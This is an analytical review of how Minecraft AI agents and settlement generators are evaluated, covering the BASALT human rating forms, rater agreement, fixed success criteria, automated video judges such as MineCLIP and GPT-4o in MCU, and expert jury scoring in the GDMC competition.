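| **Comparison of the two players** | Which player found a cave fastest? | Whose house better matched the style of the village? |

Timing the players could show who found a cave fastest, once somebody has identified when each player entered one. The question about appropriate blocks is also more factual than its label suggests, because the form defines them as the blocks used in the village's other houses. A program with access to the game's data could count them, but a roof made of the right blocks can still look wrong.

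Harm to the village is harder to judge. The form gives examples, such as taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. But players may reshape the ground to make room for a building, and raters can reasonably disagree about whether digging up part of the village path counts as harm. A yes-or-no answer also treats one broken block the same as a demolished house. Milani and colleagues report the result as "least village harm", although raters recorded only whether harm occurred, not how much.

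The more serious gap is that raters said which house matched the village's style better, but not whether either house matched it. The dataset therefore doesn't show whether any agent, or even either of the human experts, built a house in that style. Adding a direct question to the form would have fixed this.

The forms also differ in how raters were to handle failed attempts. If neither player made a waterfall, raters had to answer "draw" to the question about its location. The cave form has the same rule for the question about speed. The house form has no such rule, so a rater who saw no houses could choose either "draw" or "N/A" on style. When only one player made a waterfall, most raters would presumably favor that player on location too, so the answers about location partly repeat the answers about whether there was a waterfall.

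The meaning of a blank answer is also somewhat unclear. Milani and colleagues list the possible answers to a direct question as left, right or both, so a rater who thought neither player had succeeded presumably left the question blank, as would a rater who skipped it. On the waterfall and house forms, only the overall judgement and the explanation have the asterisk that usually marks a required field. Some apparent failures in the data may therefore be missing answers.

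### What the answers showed about the agents

Milani and colleagues compare six players on each question: the two human experts, the top two teams (GoUp and UniTeam), the baseline and the random agent. They report average scores but do not explain how they counted draws or "N/A" answers. They say this analysis covers only the 394 comparisons between these players, which would leave each player with about 33 per task, so modest differences in score could easily be noise.

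No machine-learning agent did better than the humans on any question. GoUp came fairly close on one question, creating waterfalls at a rate nearer to the human players', but it did poorly on everything else about the waterfall task, including the location and the picture. Milani and colleagues point out that recording only whether an agent made a waterfall would have hidden these weaknesses.

This is a good argument for asking more than one question, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the questions differ in form. Suppose GoUp makes a waterfall in nine attempts out of ten and a human makes one in all ten. They are then only ten percentage points apart on the yes-or-no question. But if the human's picture is always slightly better, GoUp loses every comparison, and the gap is as wide as it can be. GoUp's results therefore don't prove that it was much worse at taking pictures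 than at making waterfalls.

Some evidence suggests that the weakness was real, though. GoUp struggled on other criteria, including the yes-or-no question of whether the video ended with a view of the waterfall. The agent seems to have sometimes made a waterfall but ended the video without it in view.

The waterfall was nevertheless the task on which GoUp came closest to the humans in the overall ranking. Perhaps raters cared more about whether there was a waterfall than about how it looked, or perhaps few of GoUp's other opponents managed to make one. The answers for all 17 agents could help decide between these explanations, but Milani and colleagues don't report them.

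On the cave task, the separate questions help to diagnose why GoUp struggled to find caves. Raters thought that it searched reasonably well and went to areas where caves were likely. Milani and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck was the part of the system that recognises caves. In their retrospective on the competition, they report that GoUp's team trained this part on 10,000 images, compared with 4,000 for the part that recognises animals.

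Raters can't observe the detector directly. An agent that walks past the mouth of a cave may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it but failed to turn towards it. The developers can use the raters' answers to decide where to look first, but they would still have to test the detector on individual frames.

Milani and colleagues expect the random agent to do badly on every question except the one about harm. They don't explain the exception, but it is probably because an agent pressing keys at random gets very little done, and so does little damage. This is a weakness in the question, because an agent could do perfectly on it by standing still.

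The pen form closes a similar loophole. An empty pen would pass the test of containing no more than one type of animal, so the form requires the answer "no" for empty pens. Results for the question about harm could similarly be limited to players that built something.

Milani and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the specific questions to find out which factors most influence the overall judgement, but they don't report such an analysis. The order of the questions would complicate it. Raters answered the specific questions first, and the instructions presented these as a help in deciding who did better. A rater who has just chosen the left player on location, style and appearance is likely to choose it overall as well. A rater who already thinks that the left player is much better may also choose it on every question without considering each one, which psychologists call the halo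 effect. Both tendencies would produce strong correlations between the answers, even if style itself made little difference to the overall judgement.

The written explanations give some independent evidence about how raters weighed the criteria. In an example that Milani and colleagues drew at random, a rater preferred the player on the right because it built a house, although it used the wrong type of block. This rater gave more weight to building a house than to using blocks that match the village. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but reading all 731 explanations for the house task would show how often raters mention style as the deciding reason.

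### The tone of the written explanations

The explanations total about 114,000 words, or 37 per comparison. Milani and colleagues classified each as positive, neutral or negative, and cite TextBlob, a text-processing library, as their tool. The tables in the main text have the neutral and negative shares swapped in several places, so the figures below come from the appendix, where the shares by task and by agent are consistent with each other.

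| Agent | Average score in the ranking | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 91.8% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 91.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 73.8% | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 65.7% | 9.4% | 24.9% |
| Baseline | −0.32 | 65.0% | 9.0% | 26.0% |
| Random agent | −1.35 | 63.2% | 8.3% | 28.5% |

Explanations were clearly more positive in comparisons that involved a human player, but their tone hardly distinguished the other agents from each other. The baseline and the random agent did not differ significantly in tone (p = 0.74), although the baseline scored a full point higher in the overall judgements. Even GoUp, which finished two points above the random agent, did not differ significantly from it in tone after Milani and colleagues corrected for their 15 tests.

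A small sample is not the explanation. Milani and colleagues write that the sentiment analysis by agent covers only the 394 comparisons among the six players, but the percentages don't fit this. The baseline's exact shares are 64.96, 9.00 and 26.03 per cent, and no sample of fewer than 411 explanations can produce all three. With 411 explanations for the baseline and 337 for the random agent, the percentages come out right and so does the published test statistic. The analysis therefore seems to cover each agent's matches against the whole pool. The difference in positive explanations between the baseline and the random agent is then 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. (The scores on the specific questions may also rest on more data than the text indicates.)

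The more likely cause is that each explanation describes two players, and its tone counts towards both. When a rater praises a human who has just beaten the random agent, the praise also improves the random agent's figures. TextBlob makes this worse because its standard method looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms, so "better" counts as positive whichever player it describes. Even "right" may count as praise when it only refers to the player on the right.

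Milani and colleagues offer social influence as a different reason for the generally positive tone. The raters knew that the videos came from players in a competition and may have been kind to them. That could be why most of their explanations were positive, but it doesn't explain why the baseline got no more praise than an agent that pressed keys at random. A more informative analysis would separate what each rater wrote about the left player from what they wrote about the right one.

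The share of positive explanations also varied by task, at 80 per cent for the cave, 76 for the waterfall, 63 for the house and 57 for the animal pen. Milani and colleagues suggest that raters focused on successes in the easier tasks, or that both agents had faults worth mentioning in the harder ones. The second suggestion fits the larger share of draws on the house and the pen.

They also found that explanations for the pen were about three words shorter on average than those for the cave or the waterfall. They propose that raters may have had less to explain because the pen's form has many yes-or-no questions. But explanations for the house were almost as short, and that form has only one such question.

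### The missing agreement statistic

The main gap in the BEDD paper is that it does not report how often raters agreed, either on the overall judgement or on any of the specific questions. This matters because Milani and colleagues offer the dataset as a standing leaderboard, to which researchers can add a new agent by having new raters compare it with the existing agents. If the new raters care about different things from the raters of 2022, the new agent's score will partly reflect that difference. Milani and colleagues also hope that others will train models to predict the raters' choices. Without knowing how often two people agree, researchers cannot tell whether a model that matches 70 per cent of the choices predicts them poorly or about as well as another person would.

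With ten seeds per task, the 17 agents could form 5,440 pairs of videos across the four tasks. The organisers collected 3,049 judgements, so most of these pairs could not get two. Judging every pair twice would have taken 10,880. (BEDD lists eleven seeds for each task, as does *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), which reuses these worlds with fixed success criteria. That would raise the number of possible pairs to 5,984.)

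Some pairs must have come up more than once, though. If the organisers had drawn pairs at random, about 600 of the 5,440 would have received at least two judgements. Their system concentrated on uncertain matches, so it probably produced more repeats. The repeats would be enough for a first estimate of agreement on the overall judgement. That estimate would probably understate agreement across the whole dataset, because most repeats would be close matches, which are the hardest to judge.

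Agreement between raters is much easier to measure on the yes-or-no questions. Whether a player found a cave depends only on that player's video, and if there was one recording per agent and seed, each video appeared in about eight to eleven comparisons, depending on the task. The dataset therefore already contains repeated answers about the same video, mostly from different people. Researchers could use these to calculate Krippendorff's alpha for all ten quantitative questions, although the uncertainty over blank answers would remain. They could then test whether raters agree about harm to the village as much as they do about gates. The same calculation is impossible for style, because every answer about style depends on both videos.

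No one seems to have published such a reanalysis. For example, *PLAICraft* (2025), which introduces a dataset of Minecraft play with speech, cites BEDD as a step towards more systematic evaluation but does not re-examine the answers in BEDD.

The absence of a statistic doesn't mean that agreement was low. On all four tasks, the two humans came out on top and the random agent came last, which would hardly happen if raters were guessing. But this only shows that they could recognise very large differences. It reveals little about matches between two mediocre agents, which made up much of the data, and nothing about whether raters understood "style" in the same way. There are signs that they worked in different ways. The average comparison of two cave videos took 300 seconds, with a spread of 271 seconds. (The appendix calls the spread a standard error, but with 722 comparisons it can only sensibly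 be a standard deviation.)

### What a repeat study would need

*GAMEGO* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to develop computer games, offers a useful example for a repeat of BASALT. The same six experts judged the available pairs of games without knowing which model had made each game. They played each game to the end before deciding, and could declare a tie. Because several people judged the same games, the paper can report how often two of them agreed. It gives only raw agreement, but a repeat of BASALT should also report agreement corrected for chance.

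Such a study could reuse the recordings from 2022, so it would not need new agents. Researchers could draw 50 pairs of videos per task and show each pair to five raters, which makes 1,000 judgements. At the 2022 cost of about 4.87 dollars per usable answer, these would cost roughly 4,900 dollars, a third of what the original collection cost. Researchers should draw the pairs at random, or include set numbers of close and one-sided matches, because agreement depends heavily on how difficult the pairs are to judge.

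For the comparative questions, the researchers should calculate Krippendorff's alpha with left, draw and right as an ordered scale. They should handle "N/A" separately. If one rater thinks there are two houses to compare and another thinks there are none, discarding the second answer would hide a basic disagreement.

Raters should also see some pairs again a few weeks later, with the left and right videos swapped. A rater who contradicts their earlier answer is either uncertain or influenced by the position of the videos. If raters are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they probably have different standards, and asking them to watch more carefully won't help.

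A study could test whether raters judge style separately from everything else by having one group answer only the question about style and another give only an overall judgement. If the first group's style answers differ noticeably from those of raters who fill in the whole form, the rest of the form affects answers about style. The study should also ask directly, as the form does not, whether each player built a house and whether that house matches the village.

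The researchers should record how well each rater knows Minecraft. Milani and colleagues collected no demographic information, which they describe as a missed opportunity, and the instructions asked for only five hours of play. Someone with five hours of experience may never have seen a desert village. If experienced players agree with each other about style and newcomers don't, recruiting more experienced raters could improve the ratings. If experienced players disagree just as much, the problem is more likely to be the question or differences in taste.

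## Fixed success criteria and automated judges in later Minecraft evaluations

The BEDD benchmark requires human raters for the final evaluation, so adding a new agent to the BASALT ranking means hiring raters again. Milani and colleagues also encourage researchers to automate earlier rounds, when a team mainly wants to know whether its latest change helped. Other researchers have since published final results without raters. Some replace the loosely specified task with a fixed pass-or-fail condition, and others use a model to score video of the agent.

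### BASALT tasks with fixed criteria

A recent example of a fixed condition comes from *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, in which a team at MIT tests an agent called Mirror on the four BASALT tasks. One part of Mirror generates a short video of what a human player would do next, and another part works out which key presses and mouse movements would produce it. The first part learned from recordings of people doing the tasks, so Mirror needed no reward function. To compare it with other agents, the team chose criteria that it calls objective:

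| Task | Criterion for success | Other requirements in the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | The agent enters a cave or ravine | Stop inside it, and don't dig down from the surface |
| Waterfall | The agent places a water bucket, and the waterfall is in view in the final frame | The waterfall should be beautiful and the picture scenic |
| Animal pen | Not stated | A gate, at least two animals of one kind, a site next to a house, no harm to the village |
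| House | Not stated | The village's style, a suitable place, no harm to the village, a short tour |

An agent that empties its bucket on the nearest slope and keeps the water in view until time runs out would pass the waterfall test. The criterion covers roughly what the two yes-or-no questions on the BASALT form covered, and leaves out everything that made the task hard to specify. Milani and colleagues warn that such proxy measures are easy to exploit once an agent optimises for them. This matters less here than it would in training, because Mirror learned from human recordings and was not rewarded for meeting the criterion.

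BEDD uses an even simpler criterion for its human recordings. An attempt counted as a success if the player ended it by hand instead of dying or running out of time, and 95 per cent of attempts passed. This criterion is reasonable for paid players who know when they have finished, but an agent that pressed Escape immediately would also pass.

The MIT team took the competition agents' recordings from BEDD, so the team's success rates can be set beside the scores (in brackets) that Milani and colleagues calculated from human comparisons.

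| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 95% (1.94 and 2.52) | 100% (1.94 and 2.42) | 95% (2.52 and 2.46) | 100% (2.28 and 2.34) |
| GoUp | 36% (0.31) | 36% (1.21) | 18% (0.28) | 91% (1.11) |
| UniTeam | 64% (0.56) | 0% (−0.10) | 0% (0.02) | 0% (0.04) |
| KAIROS | 27% (−0.35) | 0% (−0.32) | 0% (−0.41) | 0% (−0.36) |
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
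| Mirror, trained with expert actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |

On the cave task, the three competition agents ranked in the same order by success rate as by the raters' judgements. On the house task, GoUp's 91 per cent success rate suggests that its scripted building routine had nearly solved the task, yet raters placed it more than a full point below both humans. Both results can be true, because an agent can pass every time and still lose every comparison. But no success criterion was stated, so nobody can tell what the 91 per cent means or whether any of those houses matched the village.

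GoUp did worse under the waterfall criterion than with the raters. The MIT team reports that GoUp could place the water but sometimes froze once underwater, which may explain why it made waterfalls more reliably than it photographed them. A rater can prefer a waterfall without a picture to no waterfall, but both fail the fixed criterion.

Mirror and GoUp have the same success rate on the waterfall task, and no rater has compared them. The MIT team describes Mirror's waterfalls as similar to human ones, but the success criterion cannot test this claim. All the agents' percentages are based on only eleven attempts, one per world, so 36 per cent is four successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 65 per cent. On the cave task, Mirror succeeded in only two more worlds than UniTeam.

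### MineDojo's learned success test

Writing a fixed criterion for every task is impractical for a benchmark with thousands of tasks. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected 1,560 "creative" Minecraft tasks without a simple test of success. To help score them, they trained MineCLIP, a model that rates how well a sentence matches a video, on 640,000 short YouTube clips and their transcripts. An attempt counted as successful if its match with the task description exceeded a threshold.

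To test this, people assembled 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each of four tasks: finding a nether portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet. Fan and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's "successes" that people also call successes, with recall $R$, the share of people's successes that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

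MineCLIP scored between 97.4 and 100 on a scale up to 100. A model that called every attempt a success would have scored 67.

These four tasks are hardly fuzzy, though, since people seldom disagree about whether the screen shows an ocean. A set with only two labels also has no category for doubtful attempts. A more serious problem is that MineCLIP supplied the only reward for training agents on these tasks and was then used to measure how often the trained agents succeeded, so an agent that had learned to exploit MineCLIP's errors would have received a high success rate.

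### How MCU scores a video

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCU*, use a general-purpose model, GPT-4o, as the judge. Their benchmark has 3,452 basic tasks, which can also be combined into longer ones. GPT-4o first writes scoring criteria for the task under six headings:

- task progress, meaning the key steps towards completion
- action control, or avoiding irrelevant actions
- material usage
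- task efficiency
- error recognition, which includes correcting the error
- creative attempts.

The automated judge then receives every 30th frame of the recording, or one every 1.5 seconds at the game's usual speed. For each heading, it must cite evidence from the video before giving a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The scoring prompt in the appendix uses a finer scale, with ranges such as 0.4 to 0.6 for partial success. In a trial with 30 samples, automated judging was about eight times cheaper than human annotation and nearly five times faster.

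The judge, GPT-4o, can give credit for partial success. In one published example, an agent stacked two snow blocks and put a carved pumpkin on top, but no snow golem appeared. GPT-4o rated the agent's task progress as partial and marked it down for scattering unnecessary snow around the structure.

But the criteria can bring back the problem that the judge is supposed to solve. Zheng and colleagues show GPT-4o how to write criteria using the example of a house, where progress means building four walls, a roof and a door. They also tell the judge to ignore artistic qualities when it scores progress. None of the six headings covers whether a building suits its surroundings. The creativity heading might even lower the scores of good houses in the BASALT task, because a house that faithfully follows the village style has little that looks inventive.

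### Where the 91.5 per cent comes from

Zheng and colleagues compared the judge with people on 500 recordings of agents and human players doing 60 tasks, though the appendix describes ten recordings per task, which would make 600. They recruited 20 expert Minecraft players, who each passed a quiz adapted from BASALT's and then worked for an hour.

In the comparative test, the players saw two recordings of the same task and answered "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad". In the absolute test, they scored single recordings under the six headings, which produced 227 ratings. The table shows Pearson correlations for the absolute test, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

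| Heading | Comparisons: F1 of the judge | Absolute ratings: judge with humans | Absolute ratings: humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 84.0 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Action control | 96.0 | 0.76 | Not reported |
| Task efficiency | 92.0 | 0.75 | Not reported |
| Material usage | 91.0 | 0.70 | Not reported |
| Error recognition | 86.0 | 0.68 | Not reported |
| Creative attempts | 100.0 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
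| Average | 91.5 | 0.72 | |

The abstract of *MCU* reports 91.5 per cent alignment with human ratings. This figure is the plain average of the six F1 scores in the comparative test, so it doesn't cover the absolute scores the benchmark uses to report agents' performance. It also isn't strictly a rate of agreement. For two recordings labelled A and B, an F1 score can depend on which answer counts as positive, and Zheng and colleagues don't say how they handled this.

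The average also hides the judge's weakest result, on task progress, the heading closest to whether the agent did the task. A breakdown by type of task has the same average as progress, 84.0, so it probably refers to progress. In that breakdown, the judge scored 100 on both survival and exploration, 85 on building, 73 on mining and only 62 on crafting, where success can depend on small details in a menu. MineCLIP averaged 34.6 on the same test, far below its results on the four tasks in *MineDojo*. The tests differ, but the drop shows that a high score on a few clear-cut tasks is a poor guide to how a judge will perform elsewhere.

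Creativity has the best result in the comparisons, a perfect 100, but the worst in the absolute ratings. The 100 may be based on very few pairs. The judge gave four agents average scores of only about 5 to 6 per cent on creative attempts in the easy version of the standard test, so in most pairs neither agent would have done anything creative. Zheng and colleagues discarded such pairs if the players marked them as ties or as both bad, and they don't report how many pairs remained under each heading.

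### The effect of dropping ties

Only 236 pairs remained after Zheng and colleagues removed those marked "tie" or "both are bad". They don't say how many they removed, so nobody can work out what the agreement would have been on all the pairs. An invented example with 100 pairs shows how large the difference can be:

| | Person: A better | Person: B better | Person: tie or both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
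| Judge: A better | 23 | 2 | 15 |
| Judge: B better | 2 | 23 | 15 |
| Judge: tie or both bad | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The person picked a winner in 50 of the 100 pairs, and the judge picked the same one in 46 of those, which gives 92 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.84. Across all 100 pairs, the judge agrees with the person 66 times, and kappa drops to 0.51. The first figures are higher because they leave out the 30 pairs in which the judge picked a winner and the person didn't.

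The filter depends only on the person's answer, so a judge's score doesn't fall when it names a winner between two equally bad attempts. If 37 per cent of comparisons were draws, as in the 2022 BASALT competition, a judge that always named a winner and was right in 91.5 per cent of the decisive pairs would agree with the raters only about 57 per cent of the time.

Leaving ties out is defensible, because raters differ in how large a difference they need before they name a winner, and a developer may only want to know whether the judge can recognise a clear improvement. For that purpose, 236 decisive pairs are a fair test, as long as the number of pairs removed is reported too. *BrowserArena* (2025), a study of agents that navigate websites, allowed "tie" as an answer, and GPT-4o matched the human label in 68 per cent of a sample of 25 tasks. The two studies' tasks differ too much to attribute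 the whole gap in agreement to ties.

*MCU* is also unclear about how the judge itself could declare a tie. According to the main text, Zheng and colleagues compared the scores the judge gave each recording, but with only five levels, two recordings will often get the same score. The appendix instead contains a prompt for comparing two recordings directly, with the instruction that GPT-4o should ideally pick a winner under four of the six headings.

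### Agreement between people as a ceiling

Zheng and colleagues don't report how often two players chose the same winner, so the 91.5 can't be compared with agreement between humans. Any such comparison would have to use the same decisive pairs, because people also agree more often when difficult cases are excluded.

For absolute ratings, they do report the correlation between people's ratings as a ceiling for the judge, but only for task progress and creativity. The judge's correlation with people was 0.05 lower than this on progress and 0.06 lower on creativity. This is better evidence for the judge than the 91.5 per cent, because it suggests that much of the disagreement on creativity comes from the people. The published p-values fit about 105 data points for progress and 70 for creativity, too few to establish that the judge is worse than a second person. Correlation would also not reveal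 a judge that scored every recording 0.25 too high.

*PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark of agents playing small independent games, checks its automated judge, the small video model Qwen3.5-9B, more carefully. Six people separately rated the same 60 videos on five levels of progress, without knowing which model was playing. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.624 among the people and 0.605 when the researchers added the judge as a seventh rater. This small drop somewhat understates how much less the judge agrees with people than they agree with each other, because 15 of the 21 pairs of raters still consist of two people. If the overall spread of the ratings hardly changed, the alpha between the judge and a single person would be about 0.56.

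The researchers also tried other judges on the same videos. Gemma-4-31B-it agreed with people on yes-or-no questions about milestones almost as often as Qwen3.5-9B did (82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84.4 per cent). But it came within one level of a person's progress rating only 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.4 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and 93.0 per cent between two people. A judge that recognises concrete achievements can therefore be poor at rating the attempt as a whole.

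## Expert juries scoring generated Minecraft settlements

The annual Generative Design in Minecraft competition (GDMC) began in 2018. Competitors write programs that build whole settlements, and a jury of experts explores the results. The judges mark each entry from 0 to 10 on four criteria, whereas BASALT's raters compared entries in pairs. The entry with the highest average wins. The organisers hoped that fixed descriptions of the marks would let them track improvement from year to year. This only works if different juries use the scale in the same way.

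### Building on an unseen map

A GDMC entry is a generator, a program that reads a Minecraft landscape and then places and removes blocks without human help. *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC)* (Salge, Canaan and colleagues, 2018) sets out the original rules. The organisers run every generator on the same three maps, which the competitors have never seen. The judges receive the finished maps, along with the untouched landscapes for comparison, but don't see the competitors' names or descriptions of their methods.

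The maps for the first year got steadily harder. One was fairly level with a river through it, one was a dense jungle, and one was a mountainous island with hardly any flat ground.

The organisers deliberately gave the competition no formula for measuring success. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it, as with the points in the boat race.

The jury includes game designers, AI researchers, architects, city planners and people who write Minecraft modifications. Judges can open doors and follow roads, which a rater watching a video cannot do. But each judge chooses a route, so two judges may see quite different parts of the same settlement. *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Aranha and colleagues, 2021) collects accounts from judges and competitors. Michael Cook, a judge who researches automatic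 game design, writes there that he spends much of his time flying, although walking improved his sense of the space. A judge who only flies could easily miss a path that ends at a two-block step, which a player can't climb.

### Four criteria and a scale from 0 to 10

The judges receive a list of questions for each criterion:

- Adaptability is how well the settlement fits its map. Judges consider whether it follows the terrain, uses local materials and changes from one map to the next.
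- Functionality is what the settlement offers to players and villagers, such as food, protection from monsters and streets that people can walk through.
- Evocative narrative is how well the settlement's appearance tells a story about its inhabitants and history.
- Aesthetics covers whether the settlement looks good, with a consistent style, enough variation and nothing jarring.

The questions are only illustrations, and the brief warns judges not to treat them as a checklist, for example by giving two points for each of five questions. This lets a judge reward an idea the organisers hadn't thought of, but it also lets two judges mark different things under the same heading. This is clearest for functionality, where a judge could look for lighting that keeps monsters away, or for a trading harbour, which has no use in the game but would make sense in a real town. The judges explore in a mode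 where monsters can't hurt them, so they have to judge from the lights and walls whether a player would be safe. Cook doesn't play Minecraft regularly and admits that he often forgets about such things.

The descriptions of the marks, or anchors, also vary between papers. *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (Hervé and Salge, 2021) reproduces the brief that judges received. The table shows it beside the summary in *Impressions*.

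| Mark | Brief to the judges | Summary in *Impressions* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The design shows no consideration of the criterion | No discernible effort |
| 1–4 | The design addresses some aspects of it | Not described |
| 5 | A naive human could have built this | Unclear whether a human or an AI built it |
| 6–9 | Expert human level, such as planners and architects working together for a year | Not described |
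| 10 | Surprising even from a dedicated group of experts | Looks superhuman, or only a team of experts with a lot of time could have built it |

A settlement worthy of a team of experts with plenty of time scores 6 to 9 under the brief but could score 10 under the summary. This difference matters little if judges follow the brief, but a reader who knows only the summary will misinterpret a score of 7.

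The middle of the scale is a bigger problem because it is anchored to whether a human could have built the settlement, which doesn't show that the settlement is good. Plenty of people build ugly, chaotic towns in Minecraft. Cook finds this anchor potentially misleading because a judge can't easily tell which decisions the generator made. A beautiful house may be a template that the programmer designed by hand and the program copied.

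### The first jury

Four teams entered in 2018. The organisers sent the maps to 17 people, of whom eight returned their scores in time. Salge, Green and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft*, report the averages:

| Competitor | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filip Skwarski | 5.42 | 4.71 | 3.17 | 4.21 | 4.38 |
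| Rafael Fritsch | 2.81 | 3.25 | 2.46 | 3.79 | 3.08 |
| Adrian Brightmoore | 2.33 | 2.21 | 2.13 | 3.54 | 2.55 |
| Shaofang Ye and Changxing Cao | 0.96 | 2.96 | 2.13 | 2.75 | 2.20 |

The overall marks below 5 suggest that none of the settlements passed for human work, which a ranking from pairwise comparisons could not have shown. The criteria seem to have measured partly different things. Ye and Cao's generator flattened the whole site before building and received by far the lowest mark for adaptability. But its functionality mark was better than Brightmoore's, whose large houses had stairs and several floors but no roads between them and very little light.

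Seven of the eight judges put the same entry first. If they had each picked one of the four entries at random, seven or more would have agreed about once in 650 competitions. Yet the average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.51, which Salge and colleagues call decent reliability. Averaging the scores of eight such judges would give a reliability of about 0.89.

That figure may overstate the judges' agreement. The report doesn't specify whether the correlation covers overall scores or all four criteria together. If it covers all four, some of the correlation could come from judges giving every entry low marks for narrative and higher ones for aesthetics, even if they didn't agree at all about which entry was better.

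### Agreeing on the winner but not on the scores

An invented jury of three shows how judges can agree on the winner and on little else:

| Entry | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

All three judges put A first, and A wins by two points. The correlation between any two judges is 0.40, a little lower than in the real jury. All of this agreement comes from A, because each judge puts the other three entries in a different order. Without A, the correlation between any two judges drops to −0.50.

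The judges also disagree about how good A is. Judge 1 considers it worse than a naive human's work, while Judge 2 puts it at expert level. The intraclass correlation of these marks is 0.40 for consistency but only 0.12 for absolute agreement, because Judge 2's marks average four points higher than Judge 1's.

A judge's strictness doesn't change who wins, since it applies to every entry, but it does affect A's score. If Judge 2 doesn't return scores, A's average falls from 5 to 4, and if Judge 1 doesn't, it rises to 6, though A wins in both cases. In 2018 more than half of the people who received the maps returned no scores in time, so the winner's 4.38 depends partly on which judges finished.

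### Computed metrics against the jury's marks

Experts need a lot of time to explore the settlements, and the number of entries grew from four in 2018 to 11 in 2020. It reached 20 in 2021, which gave each judge 60 settlements to score, according to *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (2022). A program that predicted the jury's marks would therefore be useful, at least to competitors who want to test their generators before submitting them.

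Hervé and Salge tried 14 metrics. Some measure what share of the blocks the generator added serve a particular purpose, such as giving light, providing food or decorating. Others count how many types of block appear, or how many crafting steps a player would need to make them from local resources. The rest describe the settlement's shape, for example how much surface a player can stand on or how predictable each block is from its neighbour.

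Hervé and Salge were able to run ten generators from the first three competitions. They set each one to build settlements at 20 locations on a new map, but two crashed before finishing. They averaged each metric over a generator's settlements and compared it with the marks the generator had received in the year it competed. The metrics and the marks therefore come from different settlements by the same generator.

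The table shows selected Spearman correlations, which compare the generators' rankings on two measures. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.01.

| Metric | Overall | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks with a function, such as beds and chests | 0.84* | 0.75 | 0.85* | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Food | 0.82* | 0.54 | 0.81* | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Light | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
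| Number of block types | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.81* | 0.70 |
| Crafting from local resources | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Decorative blocks | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Surface to stand on | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Five of the 70 correlations passed the threshold, compared with about 0.7 expected by chance. But none would pass a standard correction for 70 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0007, because the smallest was 0.002. Hervé and Salge call the result relatively weak.

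No metric passed the threshold for adaptability or aesthetics, and the researchers conclude that both seem hard to approximate with numbers. The data don't really establish this. The light metric correlates at 0.73 with aesthetics, and the number of block types correlates at 0.81 with narrative. With only ten generators, an observed correlation of 0.81 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95, so the difference between the two correlations is too small to be meaningful.

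A better reason to think these metrics miss adaptability is that they average over 20 locations. Adaptability is about how well a settlement suits its particular map, and averaging removes most of that information. A metric for it would have to compare what the generator did on a hillside with what it did on a plain.

Hervé and Salge chose the decorative blocks metric to capture appearance, but it predicted the aesthetics marks much less well than the amount of food did. This is more likely because careful programmers add farms and also design better houses than because farms make a town that much prettier. The jury's marks for the different criteria also rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.88 between narrative and aesthetics. This could be a halo effect, or good generators may be good at several things.

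The sample also combines data from three years. If later generators used more block types and later juries gave higher marks, block variety and marks would correlate across the whole sample even if they were unrelated within each year.

A metric can also be very stable without measuring quality. The metric for crafting from local resources varied so much less within each generator than between generators that its value was enough to identify which of the ten had built a settlement. Yet none of its correlations with the jury's marks was significant at the 0.01 threshold. Even the successful metrics would make poor targets, since maximizing the number of lamps, for example, would not produce a town that people want.

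Hervé, Withington and colleagues (2023) took a different approach to the 2022 entries in *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis*. They note that most metrics don't match the quality people perceive, and instead measure what a player can see from each spot before and after the generator has built there. This shows a designer which places changed most, but somebody still has to look at them to judge whether the change was an improvement.

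### What the judges write about

Judges can add written comments to their marks, and many competitors value these more than the scores. *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria* (Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt, 2023) analyses the comments from 2018 to 2020. The study was motivated partly by a judge who followed the scoring guide in 2021 and found that their favourite generator did not have the most points. This suggests that the criteria omitted something the judge cared about, or that averaging the four marks gave it too little weight.

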